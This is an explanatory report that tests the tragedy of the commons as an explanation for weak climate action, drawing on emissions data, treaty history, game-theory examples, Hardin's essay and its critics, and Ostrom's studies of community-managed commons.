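# The Tragedy of the Commons as an Explanation for Weak Collective Action on Climate Change

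## What has to be explained, and the basic terms

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a resource that many people share and nobody controls. Each user gains from taking a little more, while all of them share the loss. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the idea its name in a 1968 article in *Science*, with herdsmen on a shared pasture as the example. It has since become the standard explanation of why governments cut greenhouse gas emissions by less than would be good for them all. These gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so a ton of carbon dioxide from Texas warms Bangladesh as much as a ton from Dhaka does. A government that cuts emissions pays for the cut at home, while most of the benefit goes abroad. If the explanation is right, governments can cut emissions too little even when they are neither ignorant nor corrupt and each acts sensibly in its own interest.

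### Emissions since 1990

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted 58.4 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, give or take 5.5, according to its executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). (A gigaton is a billion metric tons, and "equivalent" means that methane and the other gases are counted by how much they warm.) Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Those rates imply emissions of roughly 36 gigatons in 1990. Even if that figure is off by a few gigatons, the world now emits at least 50 percent more than it did when governments began to negotiate.

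The 2025 total was about 0.1 gigatons lower than in 2024, well within the margin of error. Emissions from land use and forests fell by about 0.5 gigatons, partly because fewer wildfires burned, and this offset another rise in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

The European Commission's emissions database, EDGAR, is more useful for shares by country. Its *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) gives a lower total for 2025, 54.1 gigatons, because it excludes land use and forestry. China emitted 29.5 percent of the world total, the United States 11.1 percent and India 8.3 percent, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), which uses the same database. The European Union emitted 5.8 percent. Together with Russia and Indonesia, these four emitted 62 percent, according to figures in Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions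 In 2025* (2026).

Those shares only partly fit the picture of a crowded pasture. Just 16 emitters, including the EU, contribute more than 1 percent each. The small herdsman's reasoning fully applies to everyone else, since a country with half a percent of world emissions could shut down its whole economy and barely change the total. But only six parties would need to agree among themselves to solve most of the problem.

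Countries also differ greatly in what they have done. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions, by 1.8 gigatons in all, and 124 countries raised theirs, by 7.2 gigatons. The EU's emissions are 35.6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2025, China's and India's emissions hardly changed, while those of the United States rose by 2.2 percent, the largest absolute increase of any country. An explanation based on incentives that all states share has to allow for these differences.

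### The treaties

In 1992 governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and set rich countries a nonbinding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrial countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries, including China and India. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, emitted far more than its target allowed, and announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing.

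The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for a minority of countries, and many governments went to Copenhagen in 2009 hoping for a successor that would also cover the large developing emitters. They left with a short political accord under which countries set their own targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which nearly every country has joined, formalized this approach. Every party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and a new one every five years. Each party decides what its pledge contains. The targets are not legally binding, and there is no penalty for missing them. The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C.

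The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first exit lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. The second took effect in January 2026, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* had said it would. That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect only a year after formal notice, so in December 2026 the United States is still legally a party, and it cannot be out before January 2027. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president who wanted to rejoin it would first have to bring the country back into the convention.

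COP31, the 31st annual conference of the parties to the convention, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without its main political decision. Turkey and Australia, which ran the conference jointly, had proposed an "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours. It had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or raising more climate finance. Accounts of the breakdown differ. In Hürriyet Daily News's *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels taken from earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said it could not support a text that left out the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

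The failure of the Antalya pact is an awkward example of the tragedy of the commons, because some of the parties that refused the pact wanted a stronger one. Paul (2026) notes in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* that the draft contained no strong new commitments on moving away from fossil fuels. Its loss therefore probably changes emissions very little. The conference did agree on 36 other agenda items, many of them procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of the energy consumers use worldwide from just over 20 percent to 35 percent by 2035.

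### How far the pledges fall short

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with what the Paris goals require. Earlier editions measured pledges against a path on which warming stays at 1.5°C or overshoots it only slightly. No such path is left, so the 2026 edition, published on 21 October, uses the path with the lowest overshoot still possible. On that path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP also updated its path for staying below 2°C.

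| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their pledges in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |

The pledges deliver about half of what even the 2°C path needs. Including pledges that some countries make on condition of outside help, the shortfall in 2035 is 6 gigatons for the 2°C path and 16 gigatons for the 1.5°C path. Under last year's benchmark, the 1.5°C shortfall would have been 25 gigatons. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warns against reading the smaller number as progress, since the gap shrank because the benchmark got worse.

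Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C this century. According to The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026), fully delivering the pledges would lower that to 2.6°C, and the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their long-range net-zero targets, would lower it to 2.1°C. Keeping every pledge for 2030 and 2035 would therefore avoid only about 0.2°C of warming. Rogelj notes that many countries need stronger policies to reach their targets, but most of the shortfall comes from how little governments have promised. Complying with Paris is also weak evidence of effort because, as Rogelj adds, the countries on track have typically set targets weaker than where current trends would take them anyway.

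Governments have still taken some action. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming for the century was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The 2025 report projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if pledges were fully delivered, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. That projection has since risen to 2.6°C because of the American withdrawal and UNEP's revised estimates of past emissions. Changes of method move these projections by about a tenth of a degree from year to year, so small differences between editions mean little. Since Paris, renewable generating capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026).

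It is harder to say how much of this counts as cooperation. If a country builds solar farms because they are the cheapest way to make electricity, it no longer has a commons problem for the emissions this avoids, so the reduction doesn't show that it overcame one. But public subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped make the panels cheap. An explanation therefore has to account for why governments do act, some much more than others, yet together stop well short of a goal they set themselves.

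### Sinks, street lamps and dirty kitchens

The explanation uses terms from economics. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay, as a cinema does by requiring tickets.

A common-pool resource is rival but hard to exclude people from. Anyone may take a free parking space on a busy street, for example, but each space taken leaves one fewer for other drivers. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, and one person's use leaves no less light for others. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, such as smoke from a wood stove drifting into the house next door.

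Free riding means benefiting from what others contribute without doing one's share. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the example of a shared flat where one person cleans the kitchen and all the flatmates benefit. The textbook uses the term only for people who contribute nothing. Few countries do nothing about climate change, so this report uses it for any state that benefits from others' abatement (their cuts in emissions below what they would otherwise be) and contributes less than a proportionate share. Governments disagree about what share is proportionate.

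The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is a common-pool resource. For any limit on warming, the world can emit only a roughly fixed further amount, so each ton one country emits leaves less for the others, and nobody has the power to stop a country from emitting. At current rates, the world emits around 200 gigatons of carbon dioxide every five years, and UNEP estimates that this raises peak warming by about 0.1°C each time.

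Abatement, by contrast, supplies a public good, a more stable climate. Kenya's benefit from milder warming does not reduce Norway's, and neither country can be excluded from the benefit, whatever it paid. Both descriptions fit the same act, since a ton that a country does not emit leaves a ton of room in the pool and also contributes a little to a stable climate. But the choice of description nudges people toward different remedies, because those who see a common-pool resource tend to ask how much each user may take, while those who see a public good tend to ask who will pay.

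The problem of who pays is especially clear with carbon removal. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires the world to remove roughly 320 gigatons of carbon dioxide from the air over this century and store it permanently. That is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Whoever pays to bury a ton gets the same small benefit from the cooling as if somebody else had paid.

### A game with two countries

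The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to make the incentive exact. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In a simple example, two identical countries, A and B, each decide once whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it $6 billion and brings each country, including that one, benefits worth $4 billion. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's net gain in billions of dollars and the second is B's.

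| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A does not cut | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting too (benefits of 8 from the two cuts, less its own cost of 6) and 4, the free rider's payoff, by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 2 by cutting alone and gets 0 by not cutting. Either way, A is better off by 2 if it does not cut, and the same is true for B. So neither cuts and both end up with 0, when both could have had 2. The bottom-right cell shows this noncooperative outcome, in which each player does what is best for itself given what the other does. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium.

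The result depends on the cost of a cut (6) being more than the cut is worth to the country that makes it (4) but less than it is worth to both countries together (8). If the cost were 3, each country would cut for its own sake, without a treaty or trust. If it were 9, the cut wouldn't be worth making even for the two countries together. Much of the disagreement about whether the tragedy of the commons explains climate policy is about how many of the world's possible cuts fall in the middle range, where a cut is worth its cost to the world but not to the country that makes it.

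The table also leaves out a good deal. In it, the two countries choose only once, cannot reward or punish each other, and each act like a single person who knows what they want. Real governments meet every year, trade with one another all the time, and answer at home to coal miners, carmakers and flooded homeowners, who would each put different numbers in the cells.

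## Hardin's argument and what it assumes

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asks the reader to picture herdsmen keeping cattle on a pasture open to all. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once peace comes and the herds grow to that limit, each herdsman asks what he would gain from adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, so Hardin puts the gain at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so each bears only a fraction of −1. If ten herdsmen share it equally, the one who adds the animal comes out about 0.9 ahead. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals, which leads Hardin to conclude that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

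Taken literally, these numbers describe a transfer rather than a tragedy. If the animal earns 1 and does damage worth 1 to the whole group, its owner gains 0.9 and the other nine herdsmen together lose 0.9. The group as a whole starts to lose with later animals, each of which does more damage than it earns. Hardin surely had those in mind, but his numbers are the same for every animal, so they can't be used to calculate how much the herdsmen lose or when they would stop adding animals.

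### Ten herders on one pasture

Suppose that ten herders share a pasture and that each animal costs $20 a year to keep. An animal's yearly yield of milk and meat is worth $240, less $1 for every animal on the pasture, because a bigger herd leaves less grass for each. With N animals, each earns its owner 220 − N dollars a year after costs, and the whole herd earns N × (220 − N) dollars. That total is highest with 110 animals, which earn $110 each and $12,100 together. If the herders share the pasture equally, each keeps 11 animals and makes $1,210.

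One of them, Anna, considers adding a twelfth animal. It would earn $109 but reduce the earnings from each of her other 11 by $1, so she would gain $98. The other nine herders, who own 99 animals between them, would lose $99. The group would be only $1 worse off, but the loss from each added animal grows as others follow her. Once everyone has 15 animals, a sixteenth brings its owner $54 and costs the others $135.

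The herders stop at 20 animals each. One more would earn its owner $19 but reduce the total value of the owner's other animals by $20, so no herder adds one. The pasture now carries 200 animals, nearly twice the number that would earn the herders the most, and each herder makes $400, a third of what they could have made. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, like the bottom-right cell of the two-country game.

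The same stopping rule applies to any number of equal herders. With k herders, each owns N/k animals and stops adding animals when 220 − N = N/k, which gives a total herd of 220k/(k + 1).

| Who uses the pasture | Animals | Earnings per animal | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 110 | $110 | $12,100 |
| Two herders | about 147 | about $73 | about $10,800 |
| Six herders | about 189 | about $31 | about $5,900 |
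| Ten herders | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Anyone who turns up | 220 | $0 | $0 |

Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that two users competing for a resource can already waste part of its value. The loss grows with the number of users. In the table, two herders lose about a ninth of the value and six lose about half. Six emitters produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, and having so few helps but does not eliminate the problem.

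Even in the last row, the grass grows back every year, but the herders have lost income. Karpoff faults Hardin for treating the tragedy as the physical exhaustion of the resource, when value can be lost without it. For Hardin's "ruin" to occur, overgrazing must also damage the soil so that next year's pasture can feed fewer animals.

### Lloyd's cattle and Gordon's lobsters

Hardin took the example of the pasture from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who published two lectures on population in 1833. Lloyd asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". He compared a man who puts more cattle into his own field with one who puts them on a common. In a field that is already full, the new cattle eat what the old ones would have eaten, and the owner gains nothing. On a common, they mostly eat grass that other people's cattle needed.

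Lloyd thought that both kinds of pasture have a "point of saturation" beyond which no prudent owner adds cattle, and that the two points differ. In the table, likewise, one owner stops at 110 animals and ten herders stop at 200. Hardin, not Lloyd, had each man add animals "without limit". A history of English enclosure in The Land, a British magazine, likewise complains that Hardin took a sound observation about how people behave and added the claim that it was inevitable.

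The economics came from H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023) traces his theory to a 1951 survey of Prince Edward Island's fishing industry. Catches there had not risen for years, though the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially, and the lobster fishery was a particularly bad case. Gordon argued that someone deciding whether to take up fishing joins if the average fisherman's earnings exceed the costs of fishing, without counting the fish that others will now fail to catch. Newcomers therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just pays for the effort, long after the last arrivals have begun to add less to the value of the total catch than they cost.

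In economics, a natural resource's rent is what it earns beyond the cost of working it. Under open access, where anyone may use the resource without rules, newcomers compete until the rent is gone. In the last row of the table, 220 animals yield $4,400 worth of milk and meat and cost $4,400 to keep. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected this lack of rent.

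In his model, the fish population P falls as the catch L rises (P = a − bL), the catch depends on effort E and the fish population (L = cEP), and each unit of effort costs q. The average catch per unit of effort is then ac/(1 + bcE), and under open access, fishing expands until this average equals q. Profit would be highest at a lower level of effort, where one more unit of effort adds q to the catch. If the first unit of effort brings in four times its cost, open access leads to three times as much effort as would be most profitable.

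Others had seen the problem before Hardin. In a 1919 report on salmon canning in Alaska, quoted by Karpoff, two American government biologists wrote that whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". By the 1950s, some economists were urging governments to limit entry to fisheries, according to *The "Commons" Discourse on Marine Fisheries Resources*. Parent and colleagues note that Hardin apparently made no connection between his thesis and this literature.

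### Births, sewage and the greenhouse effect

Hardin used the pasture in an argument about births. His 1968 essay began as an address to scientists in Utah, and Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, recalls rewriting it repeatedly because he kept finding fault with his conclusions. He had started from the idea, taken from Adam Smith, that people's separate selfish decisions add up to the best result for all. Reading Lloyd convinced him instead that parents enjoy their children privately while the whole population shares the economic cost, especially in a welfare state. In the essay, he therefore called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and rejected a United Nations statement that families alone may decide how many children to have.

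Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The phrase sounds harsher than most of his examples, which include parking meters, taxes and laws against bank robbery. Karpoff connects Hardin with regulations that dictate in detail how firms must operate, but Hardin called taxing "a good coercive device" and preferred making an act expensive to forbidding it.

Hardin was largely wrong about births. Since 1968, the world's fertility rate has fallen by more than half, from about five children per woman to a little over two. China used a great deal of coercion, but most countries used little or none. One likely reason is that parents bear much of the burden of raising a child, in money and in years of work, so their share of the harm, Hardin's "fraction of −1", was never small.

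Hardin also applied his argument to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner discharges waste because his share of the harm it does is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. Air cannot be fenced like a pasture, so Hardin concluded that pollution needs laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. This is close to the case for a carbon tax, although the essay never mentions carbon dioxide.

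In a later encyclopedia essay for Econlib, Hardin lists the greenhouse effect, acid rain and ozone loss as results of treating the atmosphere as a common dump. Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy* cites a 1980 paper by Chen, Winter and Bergman as one of the very few early works to describe global warming as a tragedy of the commons. That paper received four citations. The idea reached the public only in the late 1980s, perhaps helped by climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress in 1988.

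### Testing the assumptions

Feeny and colleagues (1990) observed that some people had come to treat Hardin's conclusion as a scientific law. But it holds only under certain conditions, most of which Hardin left unstated: anyone may use the pasture, the herders make no agreements with one another, each herder cares only about his own income and knows what the extra animals do to the grass, and nobody has the power to stop them from adding animals.

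English commons did not have the open access that Hardin's argument assumes. *No Tragedy on the Commons* (Buck 1985, published under the name Susan Cox) shows that only people who had inherited or received a right to graze could use them, and that rules limited how they used that right. Many villages set a "stint", a maximum number of animals for each holder. Buck calls the system a success in its time and attributes its decline to land reform, the industrial revolution and widespread abuse of the rules. That abuse gives Hardin's argument a little support, since a rule against overgrazing helps only while people follow it.

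The economists Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained in the 1970s that their colleagues mistook common property for property that anyone could use. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, likewise accuse Hardin of confusing open access with a commons, and a resource with the way people govern it. Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how communities manage shared resources.

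Hardin conceded this in 1998, when he wrote that, judging by his critics, his "weightiest mistake" was to leave out the word "unmanaged", and that he and Lloyd had analyzed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. In his Econlib essay he acknowledges stinting, which limits each person's use of a commons. He also accepts that an unmanaged commons can work if there is plenty for everyone, as there was for early American hunters, or if the group is small. Hutterite colonies, religious communities that share their goods, use shame to keep members working until they approach about 150 people.

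The remaining claim is about large groups that share something scarce without rules. It is much narrower than the claim in the 1968 essay and no longer describes an English village, but it describes the atmosphere fairly well because no government needs anyone's permission to emit. The number of governments is not far above the group size at which Hardin thought shame stops working, but governments don't live in sight of one another as Hutterites do.

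**No agreements.** Hardin's herdsmen never speak to each other, whereas governments hold a climate conference almost every year. But talking alone doesn't change the payoffs. If the ten herders promise to keep 11 animals each, Anna still gains $98 by buying a twelfth. The argument still holds if the herders can talk, as long as they have no reason to keep their promises, such as a penalty, the risk that others will retaliate, or a sense of honor.

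**Self-interest.** Hardin gave several arguments against relying on conscience. His Darwinian argument was that people who respond to appeals for smaller families leave fewer descendants, so conscience dies out. He claimed that this applies to any commons, but it is hard to see why a factory owner who cleans up his waste should have fewer children. His psychological argument was that people who give in to such an appeal suspect that others secretly think them simpletons, and that the mixed message makes them anxious. That may be a reason not to shame people, but it doesn't show that shame is ineffective. Hardin made a better argument in his Econlib essay, which is that people who hold back lose out to those who don't, and some of them then give up. In the pasture example, suppose that Anna cuts her herd from 20 animals to 11 on principle. The grass improves slightly, and each of the other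 nine herders now does best with about one more animal. Together they replace nearly all the animals she removed, and her income drops by more than 40 percent.

The philosopher Baylor Johnson argues that because restraint by one user achieves nothing in this kind of case, people have a duty to support an agreement that makes everyone cut their use, but no duty to cut their own use to a sustainable level. This argument seems right for Anna, whose neighbors undo her sacrifice, but less so where a single large user can make a visible difference or where others follow a good example.

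Hardin's argument assumes that users know they are damaging the resource. In a 2001 critique of Hardin's logic, Bryan Burke pointed out that users who do not know this may still ruin the resource, but they are making a mistake rather than facing a dilemma, and information might be enough to stop them. Hardin blurred the difference by writing that the herdsman calculates his gain "explicitly or implicitly, more or less consciously". For the climate, the assumption fails for most of the industrial era, since few governments in 1920 knew that coal would warm the planet. It has held since about 1990, but world emissions have risen by at least half since then, so knowledge alone was not enough.

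The cod fishery off Newfoundland, a favorite illustration of Hardin's thesis, shows how easily the two cases get mixed up. Its closure in 1992 put 30,000 people out of work, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. But Canada had controlled most of those waters since 1977, and its government scientists overestimated the number of fish for much of the 1980s. Bad estimates and weak regulation caused some of the damage that people often blame on open access.

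**No authority.** Hardin's argument assumes that no authority controls the commons, and he wanted people to change that. The coercion he proposed needs agreement only from "the majority of the people affected", and he mocked those who thought reform had to wait for unanimity. His point holds within a country, where a parliament can tax the minority that voted against the tax, but not between countries, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Crowe (1969), a political scientist who replied to Hardin, doubted the remedy even within a country, because organized interests tend to win over the agency that is supposed to regulate them once the public outcry dies down.

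### Hardin's politics

Some critics want to reject both Hardin and his idea. In *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons*, a post on Scientific American's website, Mildenberger (2019) calls Hardin a racist, a eugenicist, a nativist and an Islamophobe. The Southern Poverty Law Center lists him as a white nationalist. Hardin lobbied Congress against sending food aid to poor countries, and argued in his "lifeboat ethics" that rich countries should not risk sinking their own boat to save the poor.

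Hardin also expressed these views in the 1968 essay, where he suggests in passing that the "biologically more fit" ought to inherit more property and power. Much of the rest of the essay is as bad as Mildenberger says, but he misreads one passage when he claims that Hardin dwells on the benefits of letting the children of improvident parents starve. Hardin mentions this in a single conditional sentence, about a world in which the state would have no reason to control births.

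Mildenberger concedes that bad politics should not automatically condemn an idea, so he bases his case on facts. He argues that Hardin got the history of the commons wrong, that communities have managed many shared resources well, and that fossil fuel companies blocked climate policies that would have cost most Americans almost nothing. The first two points are sound, but they count only against the claim that every commons fails, which Hardin had given up. The third is a different explanation for weak climate policy, and it could be true whether or not Hardin was right.

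*Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy*, written in reply, argues that the main actors are nations and fossil fuel companies, which do gain in the short term by using up an unmanaged resource. A better reason for separating the argument from Hardin is that others reached it independently. Gordon reached it by studying fishermen's incomes, and the Alaskan biologists by studying salmon. Neither needed a theory of race or a fear of other people having children, and the calculation for the ten herders gives the same result regardless of who does it.

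Hardin's politics may still affect how people use his model. Science for the People's *Making Metaphors into Models* criticizes natural science courses for rarely teaching Hardin critically and tending to present his model as fact. His herdsmen are all alike and equally to blame, which suited his argument about overpopulation. Emitters differ, so applying the model directly to climate change can lead people to blame a rice farmer in Bangladesh as much as an oil company in Texas.

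## How local users govern shared resources, and whether the lessons reach the atmosphere

Hardin eventually claimed only that an unmanaged commons comes to ruin, which leaves open who can manage one. Until the 1980s, many scholars thought it had to be either the state, which could regulate the users, or private owners, who would each look after their own piece. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) described users of pastures, forests and irrigation canals who had relied on neither. They made their own rules, watched one another and fined those who cheated. Of the long-lived arrangements in the book, the youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

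She chose these cases because they had lasted, so they can't show how often such arrangements succeed. She wrote that they demonstrate "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of self-government.

### Cows and cheese in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families own their fields, gardens and vineyards, and share the high summer pasture, the forest and the irrigation channels. Ostrom takes the case from the anthropologist Robert Netting, who found village documents on land rights going back to 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the shared land. Buying a field in Törbel did not give an outsider the right to use the common pasture, and the existing rights holders decided whether to admit him.

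A regulation of 1517 limited the herd by barring citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Netting reported in the 1970s that the village still enforced this rule.

Cheating was hard to hide because hired herdsmen looked after all the cows together and had to count each family's cows at the start of the summer to work out its share of the cheese. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the quota and keep half the fine. Everyone who owned cattle belonged to the association, elected its officials and owed it work or fees, usually in proportion to the number of cows they sent. Members spread manure, mended paths and rebuilt corrals after avalanches.

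The pasture has stayed productive for centuries. Besides the rules, late marriage, celibacy and emigration helped by keeping the village small until the nineteenth century. Ostrom found few reports of overgrazing elsewhere in the Swiss Alps, and some of those involved several villages using one pasture without rules that covered them all.

### Too many nets at Mawelle

Mawelle, a fishing village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, lost much of its income despite having good rules for taking turns. Its fishers hauled in anchovies from the beach with half-mile nets. Only two nets could be used at once, so the owners took turns in a fixed order that gave everyone a chance at the better spot and the dawn catch. Paul Alexander, whose study Ostrom draws on, spent two years there and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

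The rotation did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons split that share, each got 1/320. If one of them helped build a twenty-first net instead, each had a full share and got 1/168. Most of that gain came from other families' catches.

A 1933 law froze the number of nets at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. After repeated petitions from the fishers, an official agreed in 1946 to stop at 77, which slowed the growth. In the 1960s, two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other owners tried to skip the new nets in the rotation, until police came to make sure the newcomers got their turns. By 1971 the village owned about 100 nets, when 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net went out seven times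 a year.

The fishers knew that the extra nets were harming them. They lacked the power to keep newcomers out, and the officials who had that power gained more by not using it.

### What a small fine does to the sums

Monitoring and fines change Anna's calculation. If all ten herders keep to 11 animals, each earns $1,210 a year, and Anna gains $98 by adding a twelfth. A fine deters her if the amount times her chance of being caught exceeds $98. When the herders count every cow, a fine of $100 is enough. If they would catch her only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $980, which is most of her yearly income, and her neighbors may feel too sorry for her to collect it.

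This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the good behavior Ostrom found, because the actual fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a cheat could gain. In Castellón, on Spain's east coast, the irrigators' books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. About 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and in a dry season stolen water could save a whole crop. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 percent of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 percent.

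Ostrom explains this by conditional cooperation, meaning that most people will keep to a rule as long as they can see that most others do. Anyone who breaks it therefore puts the arrangement at risk. If the other herders gave up their limit, Anna's income would fall from $1,210 to $400, so an extra $98 isn't worth even a one-in-eight chance of their giving it up for a single year. Monitoring also reassures the people who comply by showing them that others do too. A small fine reminds the offender, and everyone who hears about it, that somebody is watching.

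Penalties that start low and rise with each offense also allow for bad luck. In some Japanese villages, mounted "detectives" patrolled the commons and took cash and sake from occasional offenders. For worse offenses, the village could confiscate tools and horses or, at the extreme, banish people. In the village of Hirano, one detective found thirty intruders, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted day because they feared losing their vegetables. The village made them donate to the school, since a ruinous fine might have turned many residents against the rule.

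Monitoring is itself a commons problem, because the person who catches a cheat bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit, so we would expect too little of it. The successful groups made monitoring easy or rewarded the monitor. Under Valencia's rotation, a farmer waiting near the canal for his turn could easily watch the guards and the farmers ahead of him. In Törbel, the official kept half of the fines.

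### Eight principles and how they fared

The specific rules differed from place to place, but Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared seven features, and that the larger systems shared an eighth. She called these features design principles and described the list as "still quite speculative". *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies relevant to the list. It drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded, where possible, which principles each group followed and whether the group had managed its resource well over the long term. It also split three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of successes among groups that followed each principle and among groups that did not.

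| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
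| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offense | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Organization in several nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

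Groups that followed a principle did better in every row. The difference is smallest for nested layers, the only row where it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Each row covers 22 to 63 cases, because many studies did not mention every principle.

The 31 studies that never explicitly discussed the principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that did, which suggests that the support does not come only from admirers being quicker to notice the principles in successful cases. Cause and effect are harder to separate. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. They also left open whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community, which they had not tested.

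### From the alp to the atmosphere

The closest Swiss parallel to the climate is the pasture that several villages used without common rules. The atmosphere is easy to define as a resource, since there is only one, but nobody can shut users out. A newcomer to Törbel had to ask for grazing rights, whereas a country that leaves the Paris Agreement goes on emitting as before. In the table, limits on who may use a resource separate success from failure much more sharply than the resource's own boundaries do.

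The differences among governments are a bigger obstacle than their number. There are about 200 governments, and 1,000 irrigators in Castellón managed to share water. In the long-lasting systems Ostrom studied, users did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. In Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, about 400 fishers belonged to six groups with different interests, including small boats, trawlers and charter boats for tourists. Any limit would have favored one group over another, and the groups never agreed on one. Governments differ from one another far more than these fishers did.

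Monitoring has improved greatly. Anyone with good fuel statistics can calculate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from coal, oil and gas, and the EDGAR database does so for the whole world without relying on governments' totals. Satellites can detect large methane leaks at individual oil and gas sites. Other sources, such as forests and farms, are harder to measure, which is one reason UNEP's margin of error for world emissions is nearly as large as a year of American emissions. The monitoring principle therefore largely holds for fossil fuels. But monitoring in the villages led to fines, while the Paris Agreement requires its reviews to be "non-punitive".

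So the atmosphere has only the mildest penalties. A government that misses its target may get bad press and criticism at the next conference. Small fines worked in Japan partly because the village could ultimately banish an offender, but nobody can banish a country from the atmosphere. Trade penalties are the main candidate for a stronger sanction.

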